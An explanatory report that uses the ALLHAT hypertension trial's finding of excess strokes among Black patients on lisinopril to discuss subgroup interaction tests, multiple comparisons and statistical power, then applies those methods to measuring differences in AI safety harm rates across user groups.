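Several studies outside ALLHAT fit the prediction that ACE inhibitors lower pressure less in Black patients. *Cardiovascular risk reduction in African Americans* (Ferdinand, 2016) describes a 1993 trial that randomly assigned 1,292 male US veterans, 48% of them Black, to one of six drugs or placebo. Black men responded best to diltiazem, a calcium channel blocker, and less well to captopril, an ACE inhibitor. Captopril was the most effective drug for younger white men. In the placebo trials that Brewster and colleagues pooled, the share of patients of African ethnicity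 who reached the target for diastolic pressure (the lower number in a reading) was 46 percentage points higher on calcium channel blockers than on placebo. It was 31 points higher on diuretics and 10 points higher on ACE inhibitors, and the result for ACE inhibitors was compatible with no benefit. These trials tested one drug at a time, so ALLHAT's add-on rules cannot explain their results.

Zilebesiran, a newer injected drug still in trials, offers a more direct test of the mechanism because it stops the liver from making the protein that renin acts on. If low renin explains the weak response to ACE inhibitors, Black patients should also respond less to zilebesiran. *Addressing Disparities in Hypertension Control* (Odo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a trend in that direction in two trials, one of which had 672 patients, 28% of them Black. A trend is weak evidence, but this one comes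 from a different drug that acts on the same system.

Critics object to how doctors use the renin explanation and to a story about its origins. Savage and Panofsky cite a New York study in which renin activity varied widely within every group. No combination of race, age, sex and routine measurements could predict an individual's level. An average difference between groups is therefore a poor substitute for a renin test.

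The "slavery hypertension hypothesis" holds that captives who retained salt were more likely to survive the Atlantic crossing, during which many died of dehydration, and that they passed this trait to their descendants. Savage and Panofsky report that critics have found the hypothesis inconsistent with population genetics and with the history of West Africa. They also cite a comparison across countries in which white Germans had the highest rates of high blood pressure and Black Nigerians the lowest, which is hard to reconcile with a simple racial cause. But this evidence is about who develops high blood pressure, not who responds to a given drug. Even if the hypothesis is wrong, Black patients in the United States could still have lower renin on average, because of diet, for example. Brewster and colleagues accept that lower activity in the renin system fits the trial results, but they consider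 the cause of the differences in drug response largely unknown.

Even a real difference in average response is a poor guide to how a particular patient will respond. Savage and Panofsky quote a 2004 study of quinapril, another ACE inhibitor, which found "near-complete overlap" between the blood pressure responses of Black and white patients. Much of the difference between the averages came from factors that vary from person to person. Suppose that a drug lowers pressure by 12 mm Hg on average in one group and by 8 in another, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 12 in both. If the responses follow a bell curve, about 37% of the second group would respond better than the first group's average. A doctor who prescribed by group alone would deny many of these patients a drug that works well for them.

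A doctor can prescribe a blood pressure drug, measure the patient's pressure a few weeks later and change the treatment if necessary. But nobody can observe which patients would have avoided a stroke on another drug, so evidence about strokes has to come from comparing groups. If blood pressure explains only part of the excess strokes among Black patients on lisinopril in ALLHAT, a Black patient with a good reading on lisinopril could not be sure that it protected against stroke as well as chlorthalidone would.

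### Savage and Panofsky's case against the race finding

Savage and Panofsky, of the Institute for Society and Genetics at the University of California, Los Angeles, argue that ALLHAT's race finding and the treatment rule based on it are a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which researchers expected racial differences, designed and read the trial accordingly, and then took the result as confirmation. The trial report supports some of their five specific criticisms better than others.

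Their complaint about poorly defined categories is largely right. ALLHAT relied on patients' own descriptions of their race and never stated whether race was supposed to represent ancestry, income, diet or experience of discrimination. This seriously limits what anyone can conclude about causes. It weakens the stroke result much less, because randomisation made the Black patients on the two drugs comparable however loosely the trial defined the group. The same criticism applies to the diagnosis of heart failure, for which the trial had no standard criteria at the start. This affects the results for heart failure and the combined cardiovascular outcome, but not for stroke.

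The investigators planned both the comparison by race and the stroke outcome before seeing the data, so the charge of post hoc analysis is wrong as far as race is concerned. Savage and Panofsky themselves quote the trial's protocol, which planned for at least 55% of participants to be African American so that the results would apply directly to them, though the final share was 35%. Their criticism of the investigators' conclusion is stronger. ALLHAT was designed to test whether newer drugs prevent more coronary disease than diuretics, but the investigators ended with advice about which drug patients should take first. Most participants had switched to the study drug directly from earlier treatment. Some had probably just stopped taking a diuretic, which could have brought on symptoms of heart failure in those who moved to lisinopril. The trial is therefore less direct evidence about patients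 who have never taken a blood pressure drug.

Their third criticism, that the design was artificial, is valid because of the add-on drugs. But they then blame the artificial regimen for the 13% to 16% increase in strokes that *Major Outcomes* attributed to higher blood pressure. The add-on rules were only one possible cause of the difference in blood pressure. Even if the regimen caused the entire increase, subtracting that increase would still leave Black patients on lisinopril with at least 20% more strokes than those on chlorthalidone, though the confidence interval would only just exclude no difference.

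Savage and Panofsky also argue that the trial overstated its racial differences, because the confidence intervals for Black and other patients overlap on the combined cardiovascular outcome. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference, however, and the interaction tests were significant for both that outcome and stroke. They add that heart failure rates on lisinopril and chlorthalidone did not differ significantly. In the overall results, this is true only of cases that led to hospital treatment or death. The rates for all heart failure were 8.7% on lisinopril and 7.7% on chlorthalidone (P < 0.001).

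The last criticism concerns the Eighth Joint National Committee, or JNC 8, a panel of US experts that published a treatment guideline in 2014. The panel advised against ACE inhibitors as the first drug for Black patients, citing strokes, heart failure and combined cardiovascular disease, yet it recommended calcium channel blockers for them. This looks inconsistent because the relative risk of heart failure among Black patients in ALLHAT, compared with chlorthalidone, was 1.47 on amlodipine, a calcium channel blocker, and 1.32 on lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor. The class the panel recommended had therefore done worse on this outcome than the one it advised against.

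The panel answered that amlodipine matched the diuretic on everything else. Among Black patients, amlodipine had also done better than lisinopril on stroke and on combined cardiovascular disease, where the relative risk was 1.06. That is a reasonable defence of choosing amlodipine over lisinopril. Savage and Panofsky go too far when they describe amlodipine's heart failure result as a difference between the races, since the relative risk for other patients was 1.33 and the trial found no significant interaction.

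A more serious inconsistency is that the panel held ACE inhibitors to the standard set by the diuretic only for Black patients. Other patients also had more heart failure on amlodipine, and somewhat more on lisinopril, than on chlorthalidone, yet the panel gave them a free choice among these drug classes.

Together, the criticisms greatly weaken the idea that ALLHAT revealed something about Black people's biology. They cast much less doubt on the narrower finding that, in this trial, Black patients who started on lisinopril had more strokes than those who started on chlorthalidone.

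### Evidence from other trials

Few other trials can test that finding. Brewster and colleagues found seven trials that measured deaths or serious illness in patients of African ethnicity, and 15,094 of the roughly 22,000 such patients were in ALLHAT.

The closest thing to a second test is the LIFE trial, which compared losartan with atenolol in people with high blood pressure and a thickened heart muscle. Losartan is an angiotensin receptor blocker, which acts on the same system as an ACE inhibitor but at a later step. Ferdinand reports that Black patients did better on atenolol, while other patients did better on losartan. This is consistent with the direction of ALLHAT's result and involves a different drug, but only 533 of LIFE's participants, or 6%, were Black. The renin explanation also doesn't fully fit, because atenolol works partly by suppressing renin and so should have been at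 a disadvantage in Black patients too.

AASK, the African American Study of Kidney Disease and Hypertension, favored an ACE inhibitor, though on a different outcome. It compared ramipril, an ACE inhibitor, with amlodipine and with metoprolol, a beta-blocker, in 1,094 Black patients with kidney disease. Patients on ramipril were less likely than those on amlodipine to suffer a serious loss of kidney function, develop kidney failure or die. AASK included no patients of other races, so it cannot show whether ramipril's benefit differs by race. But it does show that ACE inhibitors can work in Black patients, so it would be too crude to conclude from ALLHAT that they don't. Avoiding these drugs could harm a Black patient with damaged kidneys.

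Two trials in sub-Saharan Africa suggest that the choice of partner drug matters as much as the ACE inhibitor. *Hypertension in Sub-Saharan Africa* summarises CREOLE, which compared three pairs of drugs over six months. Amlodipine with either a diuretic or the ACE inhibitor perindopril lowered blood pressure more than perindopril with the diuretic, so an ACE inhibitor worked well with amlodipine. In the other trial, NOAAH, amlodipine with valsartan, a drug in the same class as losartan, controlled systolic pressure better than a beta-blocker with a diuretic. Both trials measured blood pressure rather than strokes. The review also warns against assuming that findings from African Americans apply to Africans, whose health risks, incomes and responses to treatment differ. This supports Savage and Panofsky's point that "Black" is too broad a category to carry a biological explanation.

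### Three different policies

ALLHAT's investigators recommended the same approach for Black and non-Black patients. *Major Outcomes* advised doctors to start almost everyone on a thiazide-type diuretic, the class that includes chlorthalidone, and to include one in any combination of drugs if possible. An editorial titled "Diuretics Are Color Blind" took the same position. Chlorthalidone had done at least as well as the other drugs tested in both groups, and it cost less. Diuretics had fallen from 56% to 27% of US blood pressure prescriptions between 1982 and 1992, and *Major Outcomes* cites an estimate that keeping to the earlier pattern would have saved $3.1 billion in drug costs. Under this policy a doctor doesn't need to ask about race, because hardly anyone starts on an ACE inhibitor alone.

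JNC 8 took a different course in 2014, allowing patients who were not Black to start on a diuretic, a calcium channel blocker, an ACE inhibitor or an angiotensin receptor blocker, but limiting Black patients to the first two. The exception was patients with chronic kidney disease, for whom the panel recommended an ACE inhibitor or an angiotensin receptor blocker regardless of race, based on AASK. The general rule differed by race because the panel had widened the choice for everyone else. If the panel had kept the diuretic as the first drug for all patients, the same stroke result would not have required a separate rule.

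Several other guidelines give specific advice for Black patients, but the advice differs. Reddy and colleagues report that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends a calcium channel blocker first for Black adults without type 2 diabetes. The International Society of Hypertension prefers to start with a calcium channel blocker plus either a diuretic or an angiotensin receptor blocker. It favours angiotensin receptor blockers over ACE inhibitors because Black patients have a higher risk of angioedema. The European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline recommends diuretics or calcium channel blockers, alone or with a drug that blocks the renin system.

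The *2025 High Blood Pressure Guideline* (Jones and colleagues, 2025), the main American guideline, from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, dropped the earlier race-specific rule for the first drug and recommends the same four drug classes for all adults. It still mentions race in its advice on how many drugs to start with. It recommends two for everyone with pressure of at least 140/90, and gives non-Hispanic Black adults as an example of high-risk patients who may need two at lower pressures. Because the guideline favours pairing an ACE inhibitor or angiotensin receptor blocker with a diuretic or a calcium channel blocker, many Black patients who take an ACE inhibitor will also receive a drug that did better in ALLHAT.

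But a Black patient who starts on lisinopril alone would now be receiving a recommended treatment. The guideline's discussion of first drugs describes a long-acting diuretic as "slightly better" than an ACE inhibitor at preventing strokes. That fairly describes the 15% overall difference in ALLHAT, but the passage does not mention the 40% difference among Black patients. Doctors may want to know that figure even if they agree that the evidence does not justify a racial rule.

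Race-specific prescribing does not seem to have narrowed the gap in blood pressure control between Black and white patients. Savage and Panofsky cite a 2022 study by Holt and colleagues, which found that disparities persisted even where doctors widely followed the race-specific advice on prescribing for Black Americans. Doctors were not randomly assigned to follow or ignore the advice, so the study cannot show what would have happened without it. Equal blood pressure control also does not guarantee equal protection from strokes.

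Drug choice may be a small part of the problem. Reddy and colleagues describe a study of 16,114 patients at clinics serving people with low incomes or no insurance, in which Black patients had 18% lower odds of controlled blood pressure than the comparison group. Their doctors were less likely to step up treatment when pressure stayed high, which a rule about the first drug doesn't fix. Black patients also missed more appointments. Those two factors explained about a third of the racial disparities in control.

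Reporting a harm in a subgroup is therefore a separate decision from treating that subgroup differently. With the same stroke results by race available, ALLHAT's investigators recommended one drug class for everyone, the JNC 8 panel recommended different options by race, and the 2025 guideline recommended the same wide choice for everyone. These recommendations also depended on cost, other outcomes, how well race predicts an individual's response, and whether a racial rule might itself do harm. Savage and Panofsky, who want to abolish such rules, used the published breakdown to argue against one.

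## Telling a real subgroup harm from a chance finding

Chance affects who has a stroke during a trial, so ALLHAT would have reported different relative risks for Black patients and for others even if lisinopril's effect compared with chlorthalidone were the same in both groups. The interaction test checks whether the gap between two subgroups is larger than chance would usually produce. ALLHAT's analysts ran it on individual patients' records, but a reader can approximate their result from the published confidence intervals.

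### Working the test from published figures

The calculation uses the natural logarithms of the relative risks because, on that scale, a doubling and a halving of risk are equally far from no difference. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to luck. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so dividing its width by 3.92 gives the standard error.

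For strokes among Black patients, the logarithm of 1.40 is 0.336, and the interval from 1.17 to 1.68 implies a standard error of 0.092. For other patients, the logarithm of 1.00 is 0 and the standard error is 0.082. The test statistic, z, is the gap between the two estimates divided by the standard error of that gap:

z = (0.336 − 0) ÷ √(0.092² + 0.082²) = 0.336 ÷ 0.123 ≈ 2.7

If there were no true difference, z would be more than 1.96 away from zero only 5% of the time, and at least 2.7 away about 0.6% of the time. *Major Outcomes in High-Risk Hypertensive Patients* gives a P value of 0.01, which matches after rounding. Converting back from logarithms gives a relative risk for Black patients 1.40 times that for others, with a confidence interval from 1.10 to 1.78. A real difference is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

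The same arithmetic gives these results for other comparisons of lisinopril with chlorthalidone:

| Outcome and subgroups | Relative risks | z | Approximate P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke: Black and other patients | 1.40 and 1.00 | 2.7 | 0.006 |
| Combined cardiovascular disease: Black and other patients | 1.19 and 1.06 | 2.1 | 0.03 |
| Heart failure: Black and other patients | 1.32 and 1.15 | 1.2 | 0.21 |
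| Stroke: patients without and with diabetes | 1.23 and 1.07 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Combined coronary disease: patients 65 and over and under 65 | 1.11 and 0.94 | 2.4 | 0.02 |

Savage and Panofsky's argument from overlapping intervals is wrong because two estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, as the second row shows. For combined cardiovascular disease, the interval is 1.09 to 1.30 for Black patients and 1.00 to 1.13 for others. On the logarithmic scale, the estimates differ by 0.116. The intervals would be separate only if that gap exceeded 1.96 times the sum of the standard errors, which is 0.149. But the errors in the two estimates are independent, so large errors that bring the estimates closer together rarely occur in both at once. The standard error of the gap is therefore smaller than the sum, and a gap of 0.107 is enough for significance at the 5% level.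 The observed gap is large enough to be significant but too small to separate the intervals.

Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020) note in *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* that if the 95% confidence intervals of two subgroups do not overlap, the interaction P value must be below 0.05.

### Why real differences are easy to miss

The interaction test has much less statistical power than the test of a drug's overall effect. Suppose a trial's patients divide evenly into two subgroups. Each subgroup's estimate comes from half the patients, so its standard error is about 1.4 (the square root of 2) times that of the overall estimate. Subtracting one subgroup's estimate from the other's combines their errors and multiplies the standard error by 1.4 again, so the difference has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Halving a standard error takes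 four times as many patients, so detecting an interaction as large as the overall effect takes about four times the sample. In ALLHAT, the standard error was 0.123 for the stroke interaction and 0.062 for the overall stroke result, which is close to this two-to-one ratio.

Detecting an interaction half as large as the overall effect takes sixteen times the sample needed to detect the overall effect, if the two subgroups are equal in size. Unequal subgroups require even more patients. If a subgroup makes up a share *p* of the patients, and strokes are about as common in it as elsewhere, detecting an interaction as large as the overall effect takes 1 ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*)] times the sample. That is 4.4 times for a subgroup of 35%, like Black patients in ALLHAT, and 51 times for a subgroup of 2%.

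Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With 24,309 patients in the comparison, ALLHAT had 80% power to detect a stroke interaction only if the true ratio between the two relative risks was about 1.4 or more. If the true ratio had been 1.2, the trial would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of a significant result. Only an estimate of at least 1.27 would have been significant in that direction, so any such result would have exaggerated the true difference. This effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse, gives some reason to suspect that the true ratio is lower than the estimated 1.40, even if the interaction is real.

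Low power also means that a non-significant test is weak evidence of no difference. The heart failure result in the table is compatible with a relative risk anywhere from 8% lower to 43% higher in Black patients than in others, so it doesn't show that lisinopril's disadvantage on heart failure was the same in both groups.

### False alarms

Analysts who compare many subgroups risk mistaking a chance difference for a real one. If no true differences exist, each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Across twenty independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

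ISIS-2, a large trial of aspirin in people with suspected heart attacks, included a deliberately absurd analysis by star sign to show how chance can make a treatment look harmful in a subgroup. Aspirin appeared to do slight harm to people born under Gemini or Libra and a lot of good to everyone else. There are 66 ways to pick two signs out of twelve, so at least one pair was likely to look unusual by chance.

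Some false subgroup findings have affected patients. Schandelmaier and colleagues describe the first large trial of aspirin after a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. Aspirin seemed to prevent strokes in men but not in women, and for years many doctors withheld it from women. Later studies did not find the difference. In a trial of surgery to clear a narrowed neck artery, investigators compared patients on more than 20 characteristics and reported that the operation helped less in those who took only low-dose aspirin. A later trial randomly assigned surgical patients to low or high doses, and those on the low dose did better.

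ALLHAT's race finding came from a similar grid of comparisons. The trial divided patients in four planned ways and compared two drugs with chlorthalidone on six outcomes, which required 48 interaction tests. If none of the differences were real, an average of 2.4 tests would be significant. ALLHAT had three, all in the lisinopril comparison, where results differed by race for stroke and combined cardiovascular disease, and by age for combined coronary disease. So the number of significant results alone gives no reason to think that any of them is real.

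The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With this correction, the difference by race in the stroke result is significant if one counts only the four planned divisions for stroke (a threshold of 0.0125), but not if one counts all 24 lisinopril tests (a threshold of 0.002). The second threshold is too strict because the outcomes overlap (combined cardiovascular disease includes strokes, for example), so the tests are not independent. But there is no rule for which tests to count. *Major Outcomes* made no correction for the number of interaction tests.

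The P values also do not separate the race result from the age result, since ALLHAT reported 0.01 for both stroke by race and combined coronary disease by age. Other evidence does separate them. The age interaction depended on splitting patients at 65 and vanished in the analysis of exact ages. The split puts patients aged 64 and 66 in different groups but patients aged 66 and 85 in the same one. Using exact ages avoids this, although an analysis that assumes a steady trend could miss a real effect that begins only late in life.

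The pattern across outcomes also supports the race result. Lisinopril's relative risk was higher in Black patients than in others on all six outcomes. It was higher in older patients on four outcomes but in younger patients on the other two, stroke and heart failure. The outcomes overlap, so the six results by race are not six separate confirmations. But a chance finding in strokes would not explain why the relative risks of death and heart attack were also higher in Black patients.

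### How often subgroup claims hold up

*Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims* (Wallach et al., 2017) examined 64 randomised trials whose abstracts made 117 subgroup claims. Only 46 of the claims were supported by a significant interaction test. Of those 46, the investigators had prespecified 13 and adjusted one for multiple testing. Later researchers had tried to confirm only five, and found no significant subgroup difference in any of them.

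None out of five is a poor record, but five is a small sample. If 45% of such claims were true and every retest detected the true ones, there would still be a 5% chance of five failures in a row. Some retests may also have been too small to detect a real difference. The study has stronger evidence that researchers had supported their claims weakly to begin with. Unlike most of those claims, ALLHAT's stroke finding had a significant interaction and came from a prespecified comparison. But like them, it was not adjusted, and no trial has directly retested it with the same drugs.

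Because most subgroup claims never get a retest, readers have to judge them in other ways. In *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, Schandelmaier and colleagues present ICEMAN, a checklist that a group of methodologists built from 36 criteria in earlier publications. For a single randomised trial it has five questions:

- Did the investigators correctly predict the direction of the difference?
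- Does earlier evidence support it?
- How small is the interaction P value, against thresholds of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005?
- Did the investigators test three or fewer subgroup variables, or correct for the number?
- If the variable is continuous, like age, did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs?

ALLHAT's stroke result gets mixed ratings on the ICEMAN criteria. *Major Outcomes* does not mention a prediction about which group would do worse. Earlier trials had found that ACE inhibitors lowered blood pressure less in Black patients, which supports the finding, but only indirectly. The P value falls in the second-best category. The investigators examined four planned variables and a fifth chosen later, without correcting for multiple comparisons, which counts against the finding. The question about cut-offs does not apply. Under the ICEMAN guidance, two answers that probably reduce credibility usually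 limit a finding to "moderate" overall, meaning a probability of roughly 50% to 75% that the difference is real. The advice for such findings is to use separate estimates for each subgroup and note the uncertainty. The similar result for losartan in the LIFE trial might justify a figure towards the top of that range.

Schandelmaier and colleagues give the same rating to a much clearer subgroup harm, found in the CRASH-2 trial. CRASH-2 tested tranexamic acid, which helps blood to clot, in injured patients who were bleeding. The drug cut deaths from bleeding by 32% when given within an hour of injury and by 21% when given between one and three hours. But patients given it after three hours had 44% more such deaths than those on placebo. The interaction P value was below 0.0001, and the benefit fell steadily with delay. They still rate the finding as moderate, partly because no earlier trial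 or cohort study had found anything similar.

The percentages attached to the ratings are educated guesses. Schandelmaier and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary, and they doubt there will ever be enough replications to check the ratings.

*How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines* proposes that a guideline should normally ignore a subgroup result unless the trial found a meaningful overall benefit on its primary outcome. This makes sense for claims of benefit, because the sponsor of a failed drug has an incentive to search for a group it helped. But the rule works badly for harms. In ALLHAT, lisinopril had no advantage over chlorthalidone on the primary outcome, so a guideline panel following the rule would have disregarded the 40% excess of strokes among Black patients.

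### How many cases an AI subgroup needs

AI testers often ask a simpler question than ALLHAT's, namely whether one model causes harm more often in one group than in another. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of independent cases they need in each group is about

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates. Distinguishing a rate of 1% from a rate of 0.5% takes about 4,700 cases per group. If one of the groups supplies 2% of a service's conversations, a random sample would need about 235,000 conversations to include that many. A tester who makes twenty such comparisons and applies Bonferroni's correction needs about 8,900 cases per group instead of 4,700.

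Large differences take far fewer cases to detect. About 100 cases from each group would be enough for the first section's imaginary assistant, which caused harm in 10% of one group's conversations and 0.2% of everyone else's. Small subgroup tests are therefore worth running, as long as nobody treats a clean result as proof of safety. If a model's true harm rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no harm in 300 independent cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a model with 300 clean cases could still have a harm rate near 1%. When no harm appears, dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of the upper limit on the harm rate. A model that passed all of the hundred or so prompts in one of Li and colleagues' narrowest subcategories could still have an unsafe rate near 3%.

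Testers can reduce these numbers by pairing. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends comparing results item by item and reporting a confidence interval for the difference, because subtracting paired results removes the noise caused by some items being harder than others. Afrasyab (2026) did this in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, which tested four models on medical questions. Each model answered 300 items twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt to list the missing evidence and avoid firm conclusions without enough information. The share of unsafe, overconfident answers fell from 49.3% to 24.7%, with a 95% interval for the reduction of 21.8 to 27.7 percentage points. Without pairing, the same precision would have required about 60% more answers.

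This is a closer parallel to ALLHAT because it compares the effect of a change across subgroups, which here are models instead of patient groups. The reduction was 43.0 points for Claude Opus 4.8, 30.0 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 19.3 for GPT-5.5 and 6.3 for Grok 4.3. Afrasyab planned a formal interaction test across the models and corrected the separate subgroup tests for multiple comparisons. The gap between Claude and Grok has a z-score of nearly 10, calculated from the published intervals, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

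But the ranking depends on whether the reduction is measured in percentage points or as a share of the original unsafe answers. Grok gave few unsafe answers to begin with, and the new prompt removed about half of them. It removed only 37% of Gemini's, although Gemini had the second-largest reduction in percentage points. Similarly, a drug that cuts everyone's risk of stroke by a quarter prevents more strokes in groups where strokes are more common. A tester who reports that a safeguard works less well for one group should therefore give the rates before and after, so that readers can calculate both measures.

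A narrow interval can also be wrong if the grading is bad. An AI model graded the answers, and when Afrasyab had a second model grade them, the overall reduction was 13.1 points, far outside the original interval. Confidence intervals of this kind account for chance in the choice of cases but not for a grader that is too strict or too lenient.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for studies that randomly give some people access to an AI system and compare them with people without it. It warns that average effects can hide harm to subgroups, and it calls for prespecified subgroups, interaction tests and enough participants to make those tests useful. It also proposes a threshold of P < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, but allows a looser one for direct replications and very large preregistered studies.

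Together these demands require large samples. Suppose that AI access changes people's scores by 0.3 standard deviations, the lower end of the range that the guidelines suggest planning for. Detecting the average effect at the 0.005 level with 80% power takes about 600 people. Detecting a difference of the same size between the effects in two equally large subgroups takes about 2,400. Few research teams can recruit that many, and under the guidelines, those that can't should state openly that their subgroup analysis is underpowered. The guidelines are more cautious about harms, recommending that researchers report all of them for each arm of the trial, including those that aren't statistically significant. That is sensible, because a study too small to confirm a rare harm can still contribute its counts to a later analysis that combines several studies.

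When a test involves only a model and a set of prompts, researchers can check a suspicious result on fresh prompts within days, whereas a second ALLHAT would have taken years. A looser correction is therefore reasonable for the first screening. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, for instance, is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results below a chosen level, such as 5%, rather than to prevent any false alarm. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied it to the study's main tests and labelled further breakdowns, such as separate results for each benchmark, as exploratory. A developer could likewise publish subgroup results labelled as exploratory and then retest the worrying ones.

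The retest needs new cases. Bi and colleagues point out that searching a dataset for unusual groups and then testing them on the same data overstates the evidence, because the search has already picked out results that are extreme partly by chance. Small groups are especially prone to this.

### Repeated answers to the same prompt

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so testers often sample each prompt several times. Ten answers to one prompt are not ten independent cases. If the wording of one question about self-harm tends to produce a dangerous reply, all ten answers are likely to be dangerous, and testers learn little from them about other questions on the subject.

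How much the extra answers add depends on the share of the variation in results that lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. If that share is ρ, then sampling each prompt *k* times gives an effective sample of

(number of prompts × k) ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With 300 prompts, ten answers to each and a ρ of 0.5, the 3,000 answers give about as much information as 545 independent cases. A hundred answers to each prompt would raise this only to 594, and it could never exceed 600 however many answers were sampled per prompt. A tester who treated the 3,000 answers as independent would report a confidence interval less than half as wide as it should be. The same problem arises with real conversations when a few heavy users supply most of a group's data.

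Extra answers to each prompt are more useful if the tester cares only about the prompts in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Repeated sampling can measure benchmark accuracy as precisely as one likes. Estimates of generalized accuracy also depend on which questions happened to be in the test, so their confidence intervals are wider. Keller and colleagues found that some pairs of models might differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Claims about safety for a group of users are nearly always about the wider population of prompts, since those users will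 not type the test prompts.

The report recommends generalized linear mixed models, a standard method in other fields that separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, gives an example from a set of reasoning tasks. The models averaged about 83% on both a table-reading task and a formal logic task. On the table task, their answers to the same question were more consistent, but their performance varied more between questions. Adding table questions would therefore improve the estimate more than collecting extra answers to the existing ones.

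### Borrowing strength for small groups

Mixed models can also treat subgroups as related. Analysing each small group alone produces erratic estimates, while giving every group the overall rate hides any differences. A hierarchical model uses partial pooling, a compromise between the two. It estimates how much the groups' true rates vary and pulls each group's observed rate towards the overall rate, most strongly for the groups with the least data.

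Suppose that a model's overall harm rate is 2% and that the true rates of different user groups typically lie within about one percentage point of it (a standard deviation of one point). A simple version of the method estimates each group's rate as a weighted average of its observed rate and the overall rate. For a group with *n* independent cases, the weight on its observed rate is *n* ÷ (*n* + 195), where 195 is the variance due to chance in a single case divided by the variance between groups. If 3 of 50 cases in one group are harmful, its observed rate is 6%, but the weight is only about 0.2 and the estimate is 2.8%. If 300 of 5,000 cases in another group are harmful, its observed rate is also 6%, but the weight is 0.96 and the estimate is 5.8%.

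Pooled estimates are more accurate than raw ones on average across groups. They also reduce the false alarms that come from comparing many groups, so a developer is less likely to investigate small groups that just had a few unlucky results. But the method assumes that the groups resemble one another, and a small group with an unusually high risk breaks that assumption. If the group with 3 harmful cases out of 50 really faced a 10% risk, the pooled estimate of 2.8% would hide most of it. Bi and colleagues warn about this kind of excessive pooling, and about tuning a model for average accuracy, which can hide errors in a small subgroup.

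Publishing the counts alongside the pooled estimate avoids most of this danger. On their own, 3 harmful cases out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 17%. A reader who sees that range next to the 2.8% estimate can tell that the low figure comes mainly from other groups' data, and that the sensible next step is to collect more cases from this group.

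## AI safety evaluations broken down by user

An AI system can harm some users more than others in two ways. It can give everyone the same answer when that answer is more dangerous for some of them, much as Black and other patients in ALLHAT took the same lisinopril capsules with different results. To find this kind of harm, testers need to know something about the people who receive the answer. An AI system can also give some users worse answers than others, because a language model, unlike a capsule, may change its answer when a user mentions being 12 years old or writes in Swahili. Testers can find these differences by sending a model the same question from different kinds of user and comparing the replies.

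Researchers were breaking down AI results by group well before chatbots became popular. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Barocas and colleagues recount that the programs made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women as a whole or on darker-skinned people as a whole. Separate breakdowns by gender and by skin tone would therefore have understated the problem. Darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of two existing sets of test images, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new set from official photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. The companies then worked to reduce the gaps, and one later stopped developing face-analysis systems.

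### The same answer, with different risks

Someone who asks a chatbot about money or health may leave out a fact that makes the usual advice dangerous. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how much safety ratings change when the grader knows that fact. The study put 48 everyday questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions contained no personal details and asked, for example, how to tell whether drinking is becoming a problem, or whether to pay off debt or invest.

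People with experience in health care or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems, such as a low income, a chronic illness and little support from family or friends. Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It did this once for a generic user and again using a client's profile. The table shows the average ratings.

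| Model and subject | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, finance | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, finance | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, finance | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5, health | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, health | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, health | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, which the scale defines as "safe". For highly vulnerable clients, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". An average across the three levels of vulnerability would hide most of this drop. GPT-5's financial advice, for example, averages 4.6, only 0.4 points below its rating without a profile, but its rating for highly vulnerable clients is 1.8 points below.

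The breakdown does not change which model looks best. GPT-5 had the highest average and Claude Sonnet 4 the lowest in both subjects and at every level of vulnerability, though some margins are small. As with strokes in ALLHAT, it mainly shows how much more is at stake for one group.

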